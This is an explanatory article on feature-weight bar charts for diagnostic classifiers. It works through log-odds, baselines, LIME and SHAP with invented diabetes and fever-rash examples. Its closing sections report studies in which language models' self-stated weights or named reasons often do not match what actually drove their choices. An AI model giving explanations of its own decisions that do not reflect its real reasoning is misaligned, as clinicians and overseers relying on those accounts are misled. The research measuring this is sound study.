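# Feature-weight bar charts for a diagnostic classifier: what the bars measure and why they are not causes

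## What does a feature-weight chart of a diagnosis show?

A diagnostic classifier is a statistical model that takes a patient's symptoms, age, medical history and test results and returns a score for a disease. Each input is a feature, which clinicians more often call a factor. A feature-weight chart explains one patient's score with one bar for each feature. The bar points right if the feature raised the score and left if it lowered it, and its length shows by how much.

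A doctor who sees only a score of 57% for diabetes cannot tell whether it rests on a laboratory value, the patient's age or a typing error. The bars show how the model weighted each feature, so she can compare that weighting with her own view of the case.

The task is called attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it narrowly as splitting a single prediction into one number per feature. They distinguish it from interpretability, which they define as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model from its structure alone. They also distinguish it from causal effects, and they consider confusing the two a leading reason why people misread attribution results where the stakes are high.

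### Scores, log-odds and the baseline

Many classifiers compute their score in log-odds. If p is the probability of the disease, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A log-odds of zero means a probability of 50%, a positive value more than 50%, and a negative value less. The formula 1/(1 + e^−score) converts the score back to a probability. A score of 2, for example, gives 1/(1 + 0.135), or 88%. *Prognosis and prognostic research*, a guide to building prognostic models, applies this formula to the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery.

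The bars are measured in log-odds because independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds but not in probabilities. A test result that multiplies the odds of a disease by four adds 1.39 to every patient's log-odds, so a bar of fixed length can represent it. The same result raises one patient's probability from 50% to 80% and another's from 1% to about 4%, and no single bar length can represent both changes.

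Each bar starts from a baseline, usually the score of an average patient or the average score over a reference group. The bar's length is the feature's contribution, meaning how much of the difference between this patient's score and the baseline the method credits to that feature. In an additive chart, the contributions sum to that difference, a property that Sarpong and Commey call completeness. They also list an input with every value at zero as a common reference point. Image software often uses it, but it makes little sense for a blood test, since no living patient has a glucose of zero.

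The bars described so far are local, meaning that they apply to one patient. Global bars look the same, but each summarises a feature's importance over many patients. A hospital might use a global chart to see which features its model relies on in general, but the chart does not show why the model gave a particular patient a high score.

### Why it is not a histogram

People often use the word "histogram" loosely for this chart. A histogram shows how many cases fall into each interval of a single quantity. A histogram of glucose readings, for example, would have one bar for 90 to 100, the next for 100 to 110 and so on, and the height of each bar would be the number of patients in that interval. The bars cannot be negative, and their order is fixed because the intervals follow a scale.

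A feature-weight chart has one bar per factor. Glucose, age and smoking are not values on a common scale, so the designer can sort the bars in any order, most often by length. Each bar measures a change in the score and can point in either direction. A reader who mistakes the chart for a histogram may think that a long bar for smoking means that many patients in the data smoked.

A feature-weight chart divides the score for one disease among the features. It looks similar to a chart of candidate diseases, in which a symptom checker might list diabetes, an overactive thyroid and anaemia, with a bar for the probability of each. For a model that distinguishes several diseases, Sarpong and Commey attribute the score of one chosen class at a time, so a patient with three candidate diagnoses has three feature-weight charts. The bar for the same fever may point right in one of them and left in another.

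### A diabetes test with known numbers

With real patients nobody knows the true relation between the features and the disease, which makes it hard to tell whether a bar is right. An invented test avoids the difficulty. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who comes for a blood glucose measurement and has eaten breakfast, although the doctor had asked for an empty stomach. The reading follows a simplified equation:

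G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

G is the measured glucose and C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast. Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not. In the invented population, 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast carbohydrate has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and how much patients eat is independent of whether they have diabetes. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Martin and Haufe give no units, but the values look like milligrams per decilitre for glucose and grams for carbohydrate.

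The classifier sees G and C and has to judge Y. Bayes' rule gives the best possible answer, in three steps.

1. Before the test, the odds of diabetes are 0.15/0.85, and the log-odds are −1.73.
2. Subtracting the part of the reading that comes from breakfast leaves r = G − 0.4C. In patients without diabetes r scatters around 85, in patients with diabetes around 125, and in both groups the standard deviation is 10. For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is [(r − 85)² − (r − 125)²]/200, which simplifies to 0.4r − 42.
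3. The sum of the two, with G − 0.4C written back in place of r, is the classifier: log-odds = 0.4G − 0.16C − 43.73.

Martin and Haufe derive the same formula in their appendix, written as a probability. The squared terms in the second step cancel only because the noise is equally wide in both groups. If readings varied more among patients with diabetes, a term in G² would remain and the classifier would no longer be a plain weighted sum.

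For example, a patient might have a glucose of 150 after a breakfast of 100. This example is not from Martin and Haufe's paper; its baseline and bars are calculated from the formula. The average patient has eaten 60 and has a glucose of 85 + 24 + 6 = 115. Breakfast adds the 24, and the 6 is the average effect of diabetes, which adds 40 in 15% of patients. The baseline is the average patient's log-odds, 46 − 9.6 − 43.73 = −7.33.

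The patient's glucose is 35 above the average, and 0.4 × 35 = 14.0. The breakfast is 40 above the average, and −0.16 × 40 = −6.4. Those two numbers are the chart, drawn below with about one block for each unit of log-odds:

```
                      lowers the score | raises the score
Glucose 150                            |██████████████ +14.0
Breakfast 100               −6.4 ██████|
```

Starting from the baseline, −7.33 + 14.0 − 6.4 comes to 0.27, and a log-odds of 0.27 is a probability of 57%.

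A second calculation gives the same probability without using the bars. After a breakfast of 100, the equation predicts a glucose of 125 for a patient without diabetes and 165 for a patient with it. The reading of 150 is 2.5 standard deviations above the first value and 1.5 below the second, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely with diabetes as without it. The starting odds of diabetes were only 0.176, and multiplying them by 7.4 gives odds of 1.30, or a probability of 57%.

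Breakfast has no connection with diabetes in this population, but it has a bar because the classifier uses it to correct the glucose reading. If breakfast weren't recorded, readings would scatter around 109 in patients without diabetes and around 149 in patients with it, with a standard deviation of 14.1 in both groups. A reading of 150 would then look like a typical case of diabetes, with a probability of 92%. Including the fact that the patient ate a large breakfast lowers the probability to 57%, because the meal accounts for part of the high reading. The bar does not mean that a large breakfast protects anyone from diabetes.

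Ignoring the breakfast bar does not give the diagnosis from glucose alone. It treats the bar as zero, and a breakfast bar of zero means the patient is known to have eaten exactly 60, which is more information than having no record of the breakfast. The baseline plus the glucose bar is 6.67, or 99.9%, well above the 92% just given.

The other mistake is to read the baseline as the frequency of the disease. In this population 15% of patients have diabetes, but the baseline log-odds of −7.33 is a probability of about 0.07%. The baseline is so low because the "average patient" is clearly healthy: a glucose of 115 after an average breakfast is only 6 above what the equation predicts for a patient without diabetes and 34 below what it predicts for a patient with it. The 15% is an average of probabilities over everyone, including the minority whose probability is close to 100%. Labeling the start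 of the bars "average risk" will therefore mislead most readers.

### Coefficient and contribution

The word "weight" can refer to two numbers. The coefficient is the change in the score per unit of a feature (0.4 for glucose and −0.16 for breakfast), and it is the same for every patient. The contribution is the coefficient multiplied by the difference between a patient's value and the baseline value. A chart may plot either, and captions do not always make clear which.

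Only the coefficient depends on the unit of measurement. Many countries report glucose in millimoles per litre, which is the figure in milligrams per decilitre divided by about 18, and breakfast could be measured in ounces. The table shows how changing the units affects the figures for the same patient.

| Feature and unit | Coefficient | Patient minus average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, mg/dL | 0.40 | 35 | +14.0 |
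| Glucose, mmol/L | 7.20 | 1.94 | +14.0 |
| Breakfast, grams | −0.16 | 40 | −6.4 |
| Breakfast, ounces | −4.54 | 1.41 | −6.4 |

A chart of raw coefficients would show a breakfast bar more than eleven times as long as the glucose bar if glucose were measured in milligrams per decilitre and breakfast in ounces. In millimoles per litre and grams, the glucose bar would be 45 times as long as the breakfast bar. This reversal comes from the units and has nothing to do with diabetes. The contributions stay at +14.0 and −6.4 in both cases, because a larger unit raises the coefficient and shrinks the distance by the same factor.

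The usual way to make the coefficients in a chart comparable is to multiply each one by the standard deviation of its feature, so that it refers to a typical difference between patients. In this population, glucose has a standard deviation of 20.1, which gives 8.0, and breakfast has one of 25, which gives −4.0. These figures describe the model and the population, but they don't show where any particular patient falls within it.

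A bar's sign can also differ between patients. The breakfast coefficient is negative for everyone, but a patient who ate nothing, as instructed, has a breakfast bar of −0.16 × (0 − 60) = +9.6. The bar points right because a given glucose reading is more suspicious on an empty stomach. A patient who ate exactly 60 has no visible breakfast bar, although the model still uses breakfast in his prediction.

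A coefficient also depends on which other features the model contains. In the best classifier that uses only glucose, the coefficient of glucose is 0.2, half its value in the model that also uses breakfast, although the biology is the same. Without breakfast, a glucose reading is a noisier guide to the disease, so each unit counts for less. The same patient's glucose bar shrinks from +14.0 to +7.0, and the baseline moves to −4.53. A related problem is collinearity, in which predictors carry overlapping information. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide for medical researchers, warns that collinearity may make the coefficients unreliable while the predictions remain as good as before. An accurate model can therefore have coefficients that should not be interpreted individually.

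### Three meanings of "important"

Readers may call a feature important because its bar is long. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) distinguish three things this can mean, drawing on earlier work by Jiang and Owen. The feature may strongly influence the model's output, it may improve the model's accuracy, or it may be a cause, meaning that changing it from outside, with the other variables held fixed, would change the outcome itself.

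The bars measure influence on the model's output. For a model that is a weighted sum, Zhao and Hastie accept a feature's coefficient as a measure of that influence if the analyst has normalised it properly. The table above shows why they require normalisation.

Measuring how much a feature contributes to accuracy requires a different calculation, over many patients whose true condition is known. *Developing clinical prediction models* describes the simplest version, which is to fit the model with and without the feature and see how much performance falls without it. For the diabetes test, the normal distribution gives the error rates exactly. If the classifier declares diabetes whenever the probability exceeds 50%, it is wrong about 1.5% of patients with both glucose and breakfast as inputs, and about 5.0% with glucose alone. Without glucose it can do no better than declare everyone healthy,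 so it is wrong about the 15% who have the disease. By this measure breakfast is a valuable feature, because adding it to glucose removes more than two thirds of the errors. Yet breakfast has no predictive value on its own, so a researcher who screened the features one at a time would discard it.

A variant of the calculation, which Zhao and Hastie trace to the statistician Leo Breiman, shuffles one feature's values among the patients and then measures how much accuracy the same model loses. This avoids fitting a second model, but it measures something slightly different, which is how badly this particular model does when it receives wrong values for the feature.

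Neither feature in the diabetes test causes the disease. In Martin and Haufe's equation, diabetes raises glucose, and neither feature affects diabetes. Both features do cause the score, because changing either number changes the result. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* makes the same distinction in general. The input always causes the prediction, through the model, but it rarely makes sense to treat the input as a cause of the condition being predicted. This is true even of a model that is never wrong, so accurate diagnoses don't show that the features in the chart cause the disease.

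The distinction matters most for features that a patient can change. *Developing clinical prediction models* mentions them as a reason to study individual predictors, since a modifiable predictor might play a part in prevention, but only if its association with the outcome is causal. A feature-weight chart does not show whether the association is causal.

### Evidence sheets before machine learning

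Dividing a diagnosis into additive pieces is an older practice than the models that now make such charts common. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio, used in the second step of the diabetes calculation, is traditionally called the "weight of evidence". In the nineteenth century, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought of such quantities as weights added to a scale.

Researchers in medical computing took up the idea in the early 1980s, first for dyspepsia, or persistent indigestion. Spiegelhalter (1983), in *Evaluation of clinical decision‐aids, with an application to a system for dyspepsia*, discusses a microcomputer system designed to help general practitioners decide which dyspepsia patients to refer to a specialist. In 1984 he and Robin Knill-Jones introduced a general scoring method for gastroenterology. *Taking a calculated risk* (Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues,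 1987) illustrates how to derive such an index with 14 simple questions that together assess the chance of an ulcer. Seymour, Green and Vaz (1990), in *Making better decisions*, tried the method outside gastroenterology, to predict respiratory complications after surgery in elderly patients, and judged that it could be useful in a wide range of medical and surgical settings.

*Interpretable Boosted Naive Bayes Classification*, a late-1990s paper by Ridgeway, Madigan and colleagues, includes an "evidence balance sheet" that is very close to a modern feature-weight chart, but without the bars. It covers a patient who may need knee surgery. One column lists the evidence in favour: the knee locks (+172), the knee is unstable (+88), the inner joint line is tender (+49), and the patient is female (+8). The other lists the evidence against: no fluid in the joint (−62), a negative McMurray's test,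 in which the examiner bends and rotates the knee (−38), an age of 50 (−12), and the "prior evidence" (−10), which reflects how often patients need surgery before any findings are considered. The total is +195, which the sheet converts to a probability of 88%. The points must be hundredths of a log-odds unit, because a log-odds of 1.95 corresponds to 88%.

The sheet does differ from the diabetes chart in what zero means. Its entries start from the prior evidence, so a finding gets zero points if it occurs equally often in patients who need surgery and in patients who do not. In the diabetes chart, a zero, which appears as an absent bar, means an average value.

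Ridgeway and colleagues also wanted to keep such sheets readable for a stronger type of model. Boosting fits a series of classifiers, each concentrating on the patients whom the earlier ones misclassified, and combines their votes. The combined vote is accurate but too complex for anyone to read, so they used a mathematical approximation to turn it back into a sum with one weight per finding. In their tests, this readable version was at least as accurate as the boosted original. On their knee data it misclassified 13.4% of cases, against 13.8% for the boosted original and 14.0% for the simple model, and on a diabetes data set the readable and boosted versions both misclassified 24.4%.

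Naive Bayes, the simple model behind the sheet, weighs each finding separately. It assumes that findings are independent of one another both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. Glucose and breakfast violate that assumption, because a larger meal raises glucose in both groups. In the same points as the knee sheet, a naive Bayes sheet for the patient with a glucose of 150 would list −173 for prior evidence, +420 for glucose and 0 for breakfast. The total of +247 corresponds to a probability of 92%. The sheet is easy to follow and its sums are right, but this probability is far too high for the patient. Breakfast gets no points because it carries no evidence about diabetes when taken separately, so the sheet misses the correction that lowers the probability to 57%.

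Logistic regression avoids this weakness because it estimates all its coefficients together. In the diabetes test, it would arrive at 0.4 and −0.16 if it had enough patients to learn from. By 2006 computer scientists had offered a common framework for explaining naive Bayes, logistic regression, linear support vector machines and other classifiers that add up their evidence. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) surveys what philosophers, cognitive scientists and social scientists know about how people explain things to each other, then returns to the older idea of weight of evidence as a way to explain machine-learning models. For models that do not add up their inputs, the bars have to come from an additional procedure, the best known being LIME and SHAP.

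## How are the bars computed when the model does not simply add up its inputs?

The diabetes classifier is a weighted sum, so each of its bars is a feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. Many diagnostic models have no such coefficients. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the patient's data, a random forest averages the results of many trees, and a neural network passes the features through several layers of calculation. In these models the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others, which statisticians call an interaction.

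The bars are harder to compute when the effect of one input depends on another. For example, an invented model might return a probability of 0.9 for some disease if the patient has both a fever and a rash, and 0.1 otherwise.

| | No rash | Rash |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fever | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A fever adds 0.8 to the predicted probability if the patient has a rash and nothing otherwise. A weighted sum has only one coefficient for fever, so it can't represent both effects. Switching to log-odds doesn't help, because a fever then adds 4.4 with a rash and still adds 0 without one. Drawing a single bar for fever therefore requires a rule for turning the two effects into one number.

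LIME and SHAP are the best-known rules. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that both have the same form. Each replaces the classifier, for one patient, with a simple sum:

g(z′) = φ₀ + the sum of φᵢz′ᵢ over all features i

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i has the patient's own value and 0 if the method has removed it or treats it as unknown. The bars start at φ₀, and φᵢ is the bar for feature i. The two methods compute φ₀ and φᵢ differently.

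### LIME: a simple model fitted near one patient

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works with any model, because it only sends inputs to the classifier and records the outputs.

Their paper opens with a picture of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. The explanation lists three findings from the patient's history. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and "no fatigue" counts against it. The picture is an illustration rather than a measured result, and the paper's experiments use text and images.

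LIME produces the bars for one patient in six steps.

1. It describes the patient as a list of components that are either present or absent, such as "headache" or "no fatigue". The classifier may use quite different inputs internally, but a person has to be able to read the components.
2. It creates many artificial variants of the patient by switching off a random selection of components.
3. It converts each variant back into the classifier's own input format and records the classifier's output.
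4. It gives each variant a closeness weight, which is larger the more the variant resembles the patient.
5. It fits a weighted sum with only a few components to the recorded outputs, so that close variants influence the fit more than distant ones.
6. It draws the coefficients of that sum as bars.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation. The explanation ξ(x) for patient x is the simple model g that makes the following as small as possible:

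L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

f is the classifier, and f(z) is the probability it returns for a variant z. πₓ gives the closeness weights, πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance measure and σ is a width that the user sets. A small σ restricts the fit to variants nearly identical to the patient. L measures how poorly g approximates f near the patient. It is the sum, over all variants, of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is the variant written as zeros and ones. Ω(g) penalizes complexity in g, which keeps the chart readable.

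The paper sets the penalty to zero if g uses at most K components and to infinity otherwise, which limits the chart to K bars. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K components with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME, using 5,000 variants, explained one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in less than three seconds on a laptop.

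The fever-and-rash model is small enough to do this by hand. The patient has both symptoms, so the possible variants are both symptoms, fever only, rash only and neither. Suppose LIME draws each variant equally often and halves the closeness weight for every symptom it removes, which gives weights of 1, ½, ½ and ¼. Least squares then gives the sum −0.26 + 0.53 × fever + 0.53 × rash, so the chart has two bars of +0.53.

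For the patient with both symptoms, this sum gives 0.81, although the model returned 0.9. For a patient with neither, it gives −0.26, which cannot be a probability. LIME finds the best overall fit across the neighbourhood, so its bars don't have to add up to the patient's score. A different σ would have given different bars.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the patient, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well g fits the variants and showing that figure to the user. In this example, the sum accounts for 80% of the weighted variation in the outputs. A reader who saw that figure would know that the two bars leave out some of the model's behaviour near the patient, but couldn't tell from it which behaviour is missing.

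LIME can still show that a model has learned something absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on unseen posts. The bars showed that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The researchers also mention a medical data set in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the disease. Such an error is hard to find from the predictions alone, but a long bar for the identification number makes it obvious.

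### SHAP: averaging over all orders

SHAP stands for "Shapley additive explanations". It uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In a feature-weight chart, the features are the players and the score is the payoff.

The rule starts with none of the patient's features known, reveals them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. These changes depend on the order, so the rule averages each feature's changes over every possible order. For the fever-and-rash patient there are only two orders. Both start from a reference patient with neither symptom, for whom the model returns 0.1.

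| Order of revealing | Fever adds | Rash adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then rash | 0 | 0.8 |
| Rash, then fever | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The chart therefore has two equal bars, which together lead from 0.1 to 0.9:

```
         lowers the probability | raises the probability
Fever                           |████████ +0.4
Rash                            |████████ +0.4
```

Neither symptom adds anything alone, yet each has a bar of +0.4.

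With many features, listing every order is tedious, and the usual formula groups the orders together:

φᵢ = the sum, over all sets S of features without i, of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in set S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second bracket is how much the score changes when feature i also becomes known. With two features, the first bracket is ½ for the empty set and ½ for the set containing the other feature, as in the table. With three features, it is ⅓ for the empty set, ⅙ for each of the two sets with one other feature, and ⅓ for the set with both.

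### Why this rule and not another?

Lundberg and Lee justify the average with three properties that they consider desirable.

- Local accuracy, another name for completeness: the starting value and the bars add up to the patient's score.
- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the patient's input gets a bar of zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, the feature's bar does not shrink.

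They show that the Shapley formula gives the only set of bars with all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this uniqueness theorem more carefully. LIME's two bars of +0.53 fail the first property because they do not reproduce the patient's score of 0.9.

Consistency is the least obvious of the three. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows why it matters with two small decision trees that score a patient's risk from fever and cough. The first tree returns 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. The second does the same but adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, so cough counts for more in the second tree. The patient being scored has both symptoms, and the reference group is split equally among the four possible combinations of fever and cough.

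Saabas's older method follows the patient's path down the tree and attributes each change in the average score to the feature tested at that step. The table compares its bars with those from SHAP.

| | Fever, Saabas | Cough, Saabas | Fever, SHAP | Cough, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tree (20 to 80) | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Second tree (25 to 90) | 40 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

Both methods give bars that add up correctly. But when cough becomes more important in the second tree, its Saabas bar drops from 40 to 25, because that tree tests cough first and Saabas uses only the order in which the tree tests its features. SHAP averages over both orders, and its bar for cough rises from 30 to 35.

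Lundberg and colleagues also checked whether the equal split in the first tree matches people's intuition. They showed the tree to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, described it as the risk of a disease, and asked them to divide the increase of 60 points between fever and cough. An equal split was the most common choice, which is evidence that people find it fair. Fewer people gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough. The participants could see the tree, so the study did not test what they would have inferred about it from two equal bars.

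### Filling in the unknown features

The uniqueness theorem determines how to divide the score only after v(S) has been defined for every set S, so v(S) has to be defined separately. Most classifiers need a value for every input and cannot process "rash: unknown", so the method has to fill in values for the inputs outside S.

The simplest solution uses the values of one reference patient, as in the fever-and-rash example. More often, SHAP uses a reference group. It keeps the features in S at the patient's values, fills in the rest from each member in turn, and averages the outputs. In the first fever-and-cough tree, half of the group has a cough, so if only the fever is known, the score is the average of 80 and 0, or 40.

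Lundberg and Lee define SHAP a little differently, with v(S) as the average output for patients who match this patient on the features in S. This average is hard to estimate because few or no patients may match on, say, ten features at once, so Lundberg and Lee suggest assuming that the features are independent. Values for the features outside S can then come from the whole group. Sarpong and Commey point out that this shortcut, called marginal SHAP, agrees in general with the original definition, called conditional SHAP, only if the features are independent.

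The other obstacle is computing time, because the formula requires v(S) for every set of features, and M features form 2ᴹ sets. That is about a million sets for 20 features and about 10³⁰ for 100. Lundberg and Lee's general solution, Kernel SHAP, evaluates only a sample of the sets and fits a weighted sum to the results, as LIME does, but it weights each set by the Shapley formula instead of by distance. These weights are infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fitted sum to equal the starting value for the first and the patient's score for the second. In the fever-and-rash example, this constraint alone changes LIME's bars from +0.53 to +0.40, because the bars must add up to the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and the two symptoms are interchangeable in the model.

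Lundberg and colleagues found an exact shortcut for decision trees called Tree SHAP. A patient's path through a tree ten levels deep involves at most ten features, and the others don't affect where it ends. The algorithm goes down each tree once and tracks, at every branch, what proportion of the feature sets of each size would lead the patient that way. It doesn't need to list the sets, because the weight in the Shapley formula depends only on a set's size. If a feature is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who took it.

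For M features and T trees of depth D with at most L end points each, this reduces the number of steps from the order of T × L × 2ᴹ to T × L × D². With 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, the number falls from about 10³⁶ to about 10⁸, and Lundberg and colleagues report a time of 0.08 seconds for one prediction. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), this version is still the most widely used in practice, although it can give different bars for two trees that compute the same function.

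### What two equal bars can hide

The two +0.4 bars in the fever-and-rash chart are calculated correctly, but at least three different models would produce the same chart for a patient with both symptoms. One raises its score only when both symptoms are present, another raises it when at least one is present, and the third adds a fixed amount for each symptom.

| Patient | Both needed | Either is enough | Plain sum |
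|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fever only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Rash only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both symptoms | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bars for the patient with both | +0.4, +0.4 | +0.4, +0.4 | +0.4, +0.4 |

Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague entered the rash for the wrong patient. Subtracting the rash's bar of 0.4 from the probability of 0.9 gives 0.5, which is correct only if the model is a plain sum. If the model requires both symptoms for a high probability, the probability falls to 0.1, and if either is enough, it stays at 0.9. The bars correctly divide the score for this patient as she was recorded, but they don't show what the score would be if one finding were different.

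Lundberg and colleagues address this problem with SHAP interaction values. For two features, the total interaction is v(both) − v(fever only) − v(rash only) + v(neither). If both symptoms are needed, this is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. The method assigns half of the interaction to each symptom, and subtracting that half from the symptom's bar leaves its main effect, 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The interaction then accounts for the whole increase from 0.1 to 0.9, which correctly describes the model. If either symptom is enough, the interaction is −0.8 and each main effect is +0.8, because the second symptom adds nothing once the first is present. If the model simply adds up its inputs, the interaction is zero.

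Showing a separate bar for each pair of features makes the chart much larger. A model with 20 features has 20 main effects and 190 pairs, too many to take in during a consultation. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes the same trade-off: one number per feature is simple to read, but it combines main effects and interactions, and a reader cannot separate them using a single patient's chart. Comparing many patients' charts can reveal that an interaction exists.

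### The diabetes chart again

For a model that adds up its inputs, these calculations do not change the bars. Lundberg and Lee show that if the features are independent, the SHAP bar of a feature in a weighted sum is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the formula used for the diabetes chart. Each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is already known, so averaging does not change that amount, and marginal SHAP gives the original bars of +14.0 for glucose and −6.4 for breakfast.

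The published formula contains a small error. It defines the starting value φ₀ as the model's constant term, which is −43.73 for the diabetes classifier. Adding the bars to that value gives −36.13 instead of the patient's actual log-odds of 0.27. The total is correct only if φ₀ is the average score, −7.33.

The agreement also depends on measuring the bars in log-odds, because a model that is a plain sum on that scale has interactions on the probability scale. Applying SHAP to the same patient's probability of 57%, with the average patient as reference, gives bars of about +0.78 for glucose and −0.22 for breakfast. The ratio of their sizes is 3.6 to 1, compared with 2.2 to 1 in log-odds. Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME for probabilities, and SHAP software can use either scale, so a chart needs a label showing its scale.

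### Diagnosis by a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns text. When it diagnoses a patient from a doctor's notes, there is no fixed list of features to chart, so someone has to decide what each bar represents.

The chart can have a bar for each word. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which LIME explains how BERT, an early language model, classified a medical note. LIME deletes words from the note and records how the classification changes. Words are awkward units for this because deleting "no" from "no fever" turns an absent symptom into a present one. The bar for "no" therefore depends on how the model classifies a note about a patient who has a fever.

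Another option is to draw one bar for each clinical concept. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) does this for ClinicalBERT, a model trained on clinical text and used here to predict from hospital documents whether patients will die. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, separates the model's internal activity into many specific patterns, each labelled with a concept. The method then calculates how far each pattern pushes the prediction. In one version, palliative care has a value of +0.18 and walking independently has −0.29. Each value is an average over all documents in which the pattern was active, so the bars are global. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell language models as an online service generally don't provide.

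A third approach computes the bars for a different model. *LLM4CKD* (2026), which tests language models as a screening tool for chronic kidney disease, trains a conventional machine-learning model on the same patient data and computes SHAP values for that model. It then compares the resulting ranking of risk factors with the language models' priorities. The comparison is reasonable, but the conventional model learned from the patients' records and not from the language models' answers, so its bars cannot explain why a language model gave a particular patient a positive result.

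### Weights that the language model states

The easiest way to get a chart from a language model is to ask it for a diagnosis and a list of findings with a weight for each, then draw the weights as bars. The chart looks like one from LIME or SHAP, but the model generates the weights as text, just as it generates the diagnosis, and no calculation connects the two. *Explainability of Large Language Models* concludes that asking the model to explain itself is not enough to make the explanation faithful, meaning that it matches what determined the output.

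Researchers can test whether stated weights match measured ones. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did so by giving two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that the models could not have picked up elsewhere. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. A character called Macbeth, for example, chose between apartments that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute's weight for him was a random number between −100 and +100. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights.

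They then had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights behind those choices with logistic regression. These measured weights correlated closely with the random numbers (r = 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini), so the training had worked. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute. A correlation of 1 between the stated and measured weights would mean perfect agreement.

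| Correlation of stated with measured weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Models without the preference training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on the choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained to state weights correctly | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New decisions, before training to state weights | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New decisions, after training to state weights | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row rules out the possibility that the models merely guessed which attributes people usually care about, since the versions without preference training would have guessed equally well. The stated weights therefore contain information about the choices. But with a correlation of 0.54, they account for only about 29% of the variation in the measured weights, which is a weak basis for reading individual bars. After the additional training, the share is about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation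 found in people is about 0.80.

The improvement carried over to decisions for which the models had received no preferences (the last two rows). But all of the decisions were choices between two options with five attributes, and none involved diagnosis. Plunkett and colleagues leave open how the models produce the weights. The models might have some access to their own processing, or the preference training might have taught them, as a side effect, to describe the preferences.

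In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) used newer models and, in one part of their experiment, a task closer to medicine. Four families of models, including GPT-5-mini, chose between two drugs that scored low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's earlier choices and multiplied its coefficients by the differences between the two drugs' scores. These products are the bars of an ordinary feature-weight chart for each choice. They then checked whether the named attribute had the longest bar on the side of the predicted choice.

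Across drugs and two other subjects, the regression predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the named attribute had the longest bar in only 61.0% of cases. For drugs alone, the figure was 57.4%. Some of these mismatches are harmless, because two bars may be almost equally long. The named attribute differed from the one with the longest bar in 42.0% of cases when the two longest bars were close in length, and in 11.0% when they were far apart.

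Freedman and Toni then examined 314 cases in which the attribute with the longest measured bar was not the one the model had named. Removing the attribute with the longest bar changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. The measured bars were therefore a better guide to what would change the choice, though the named attributes also mattered.

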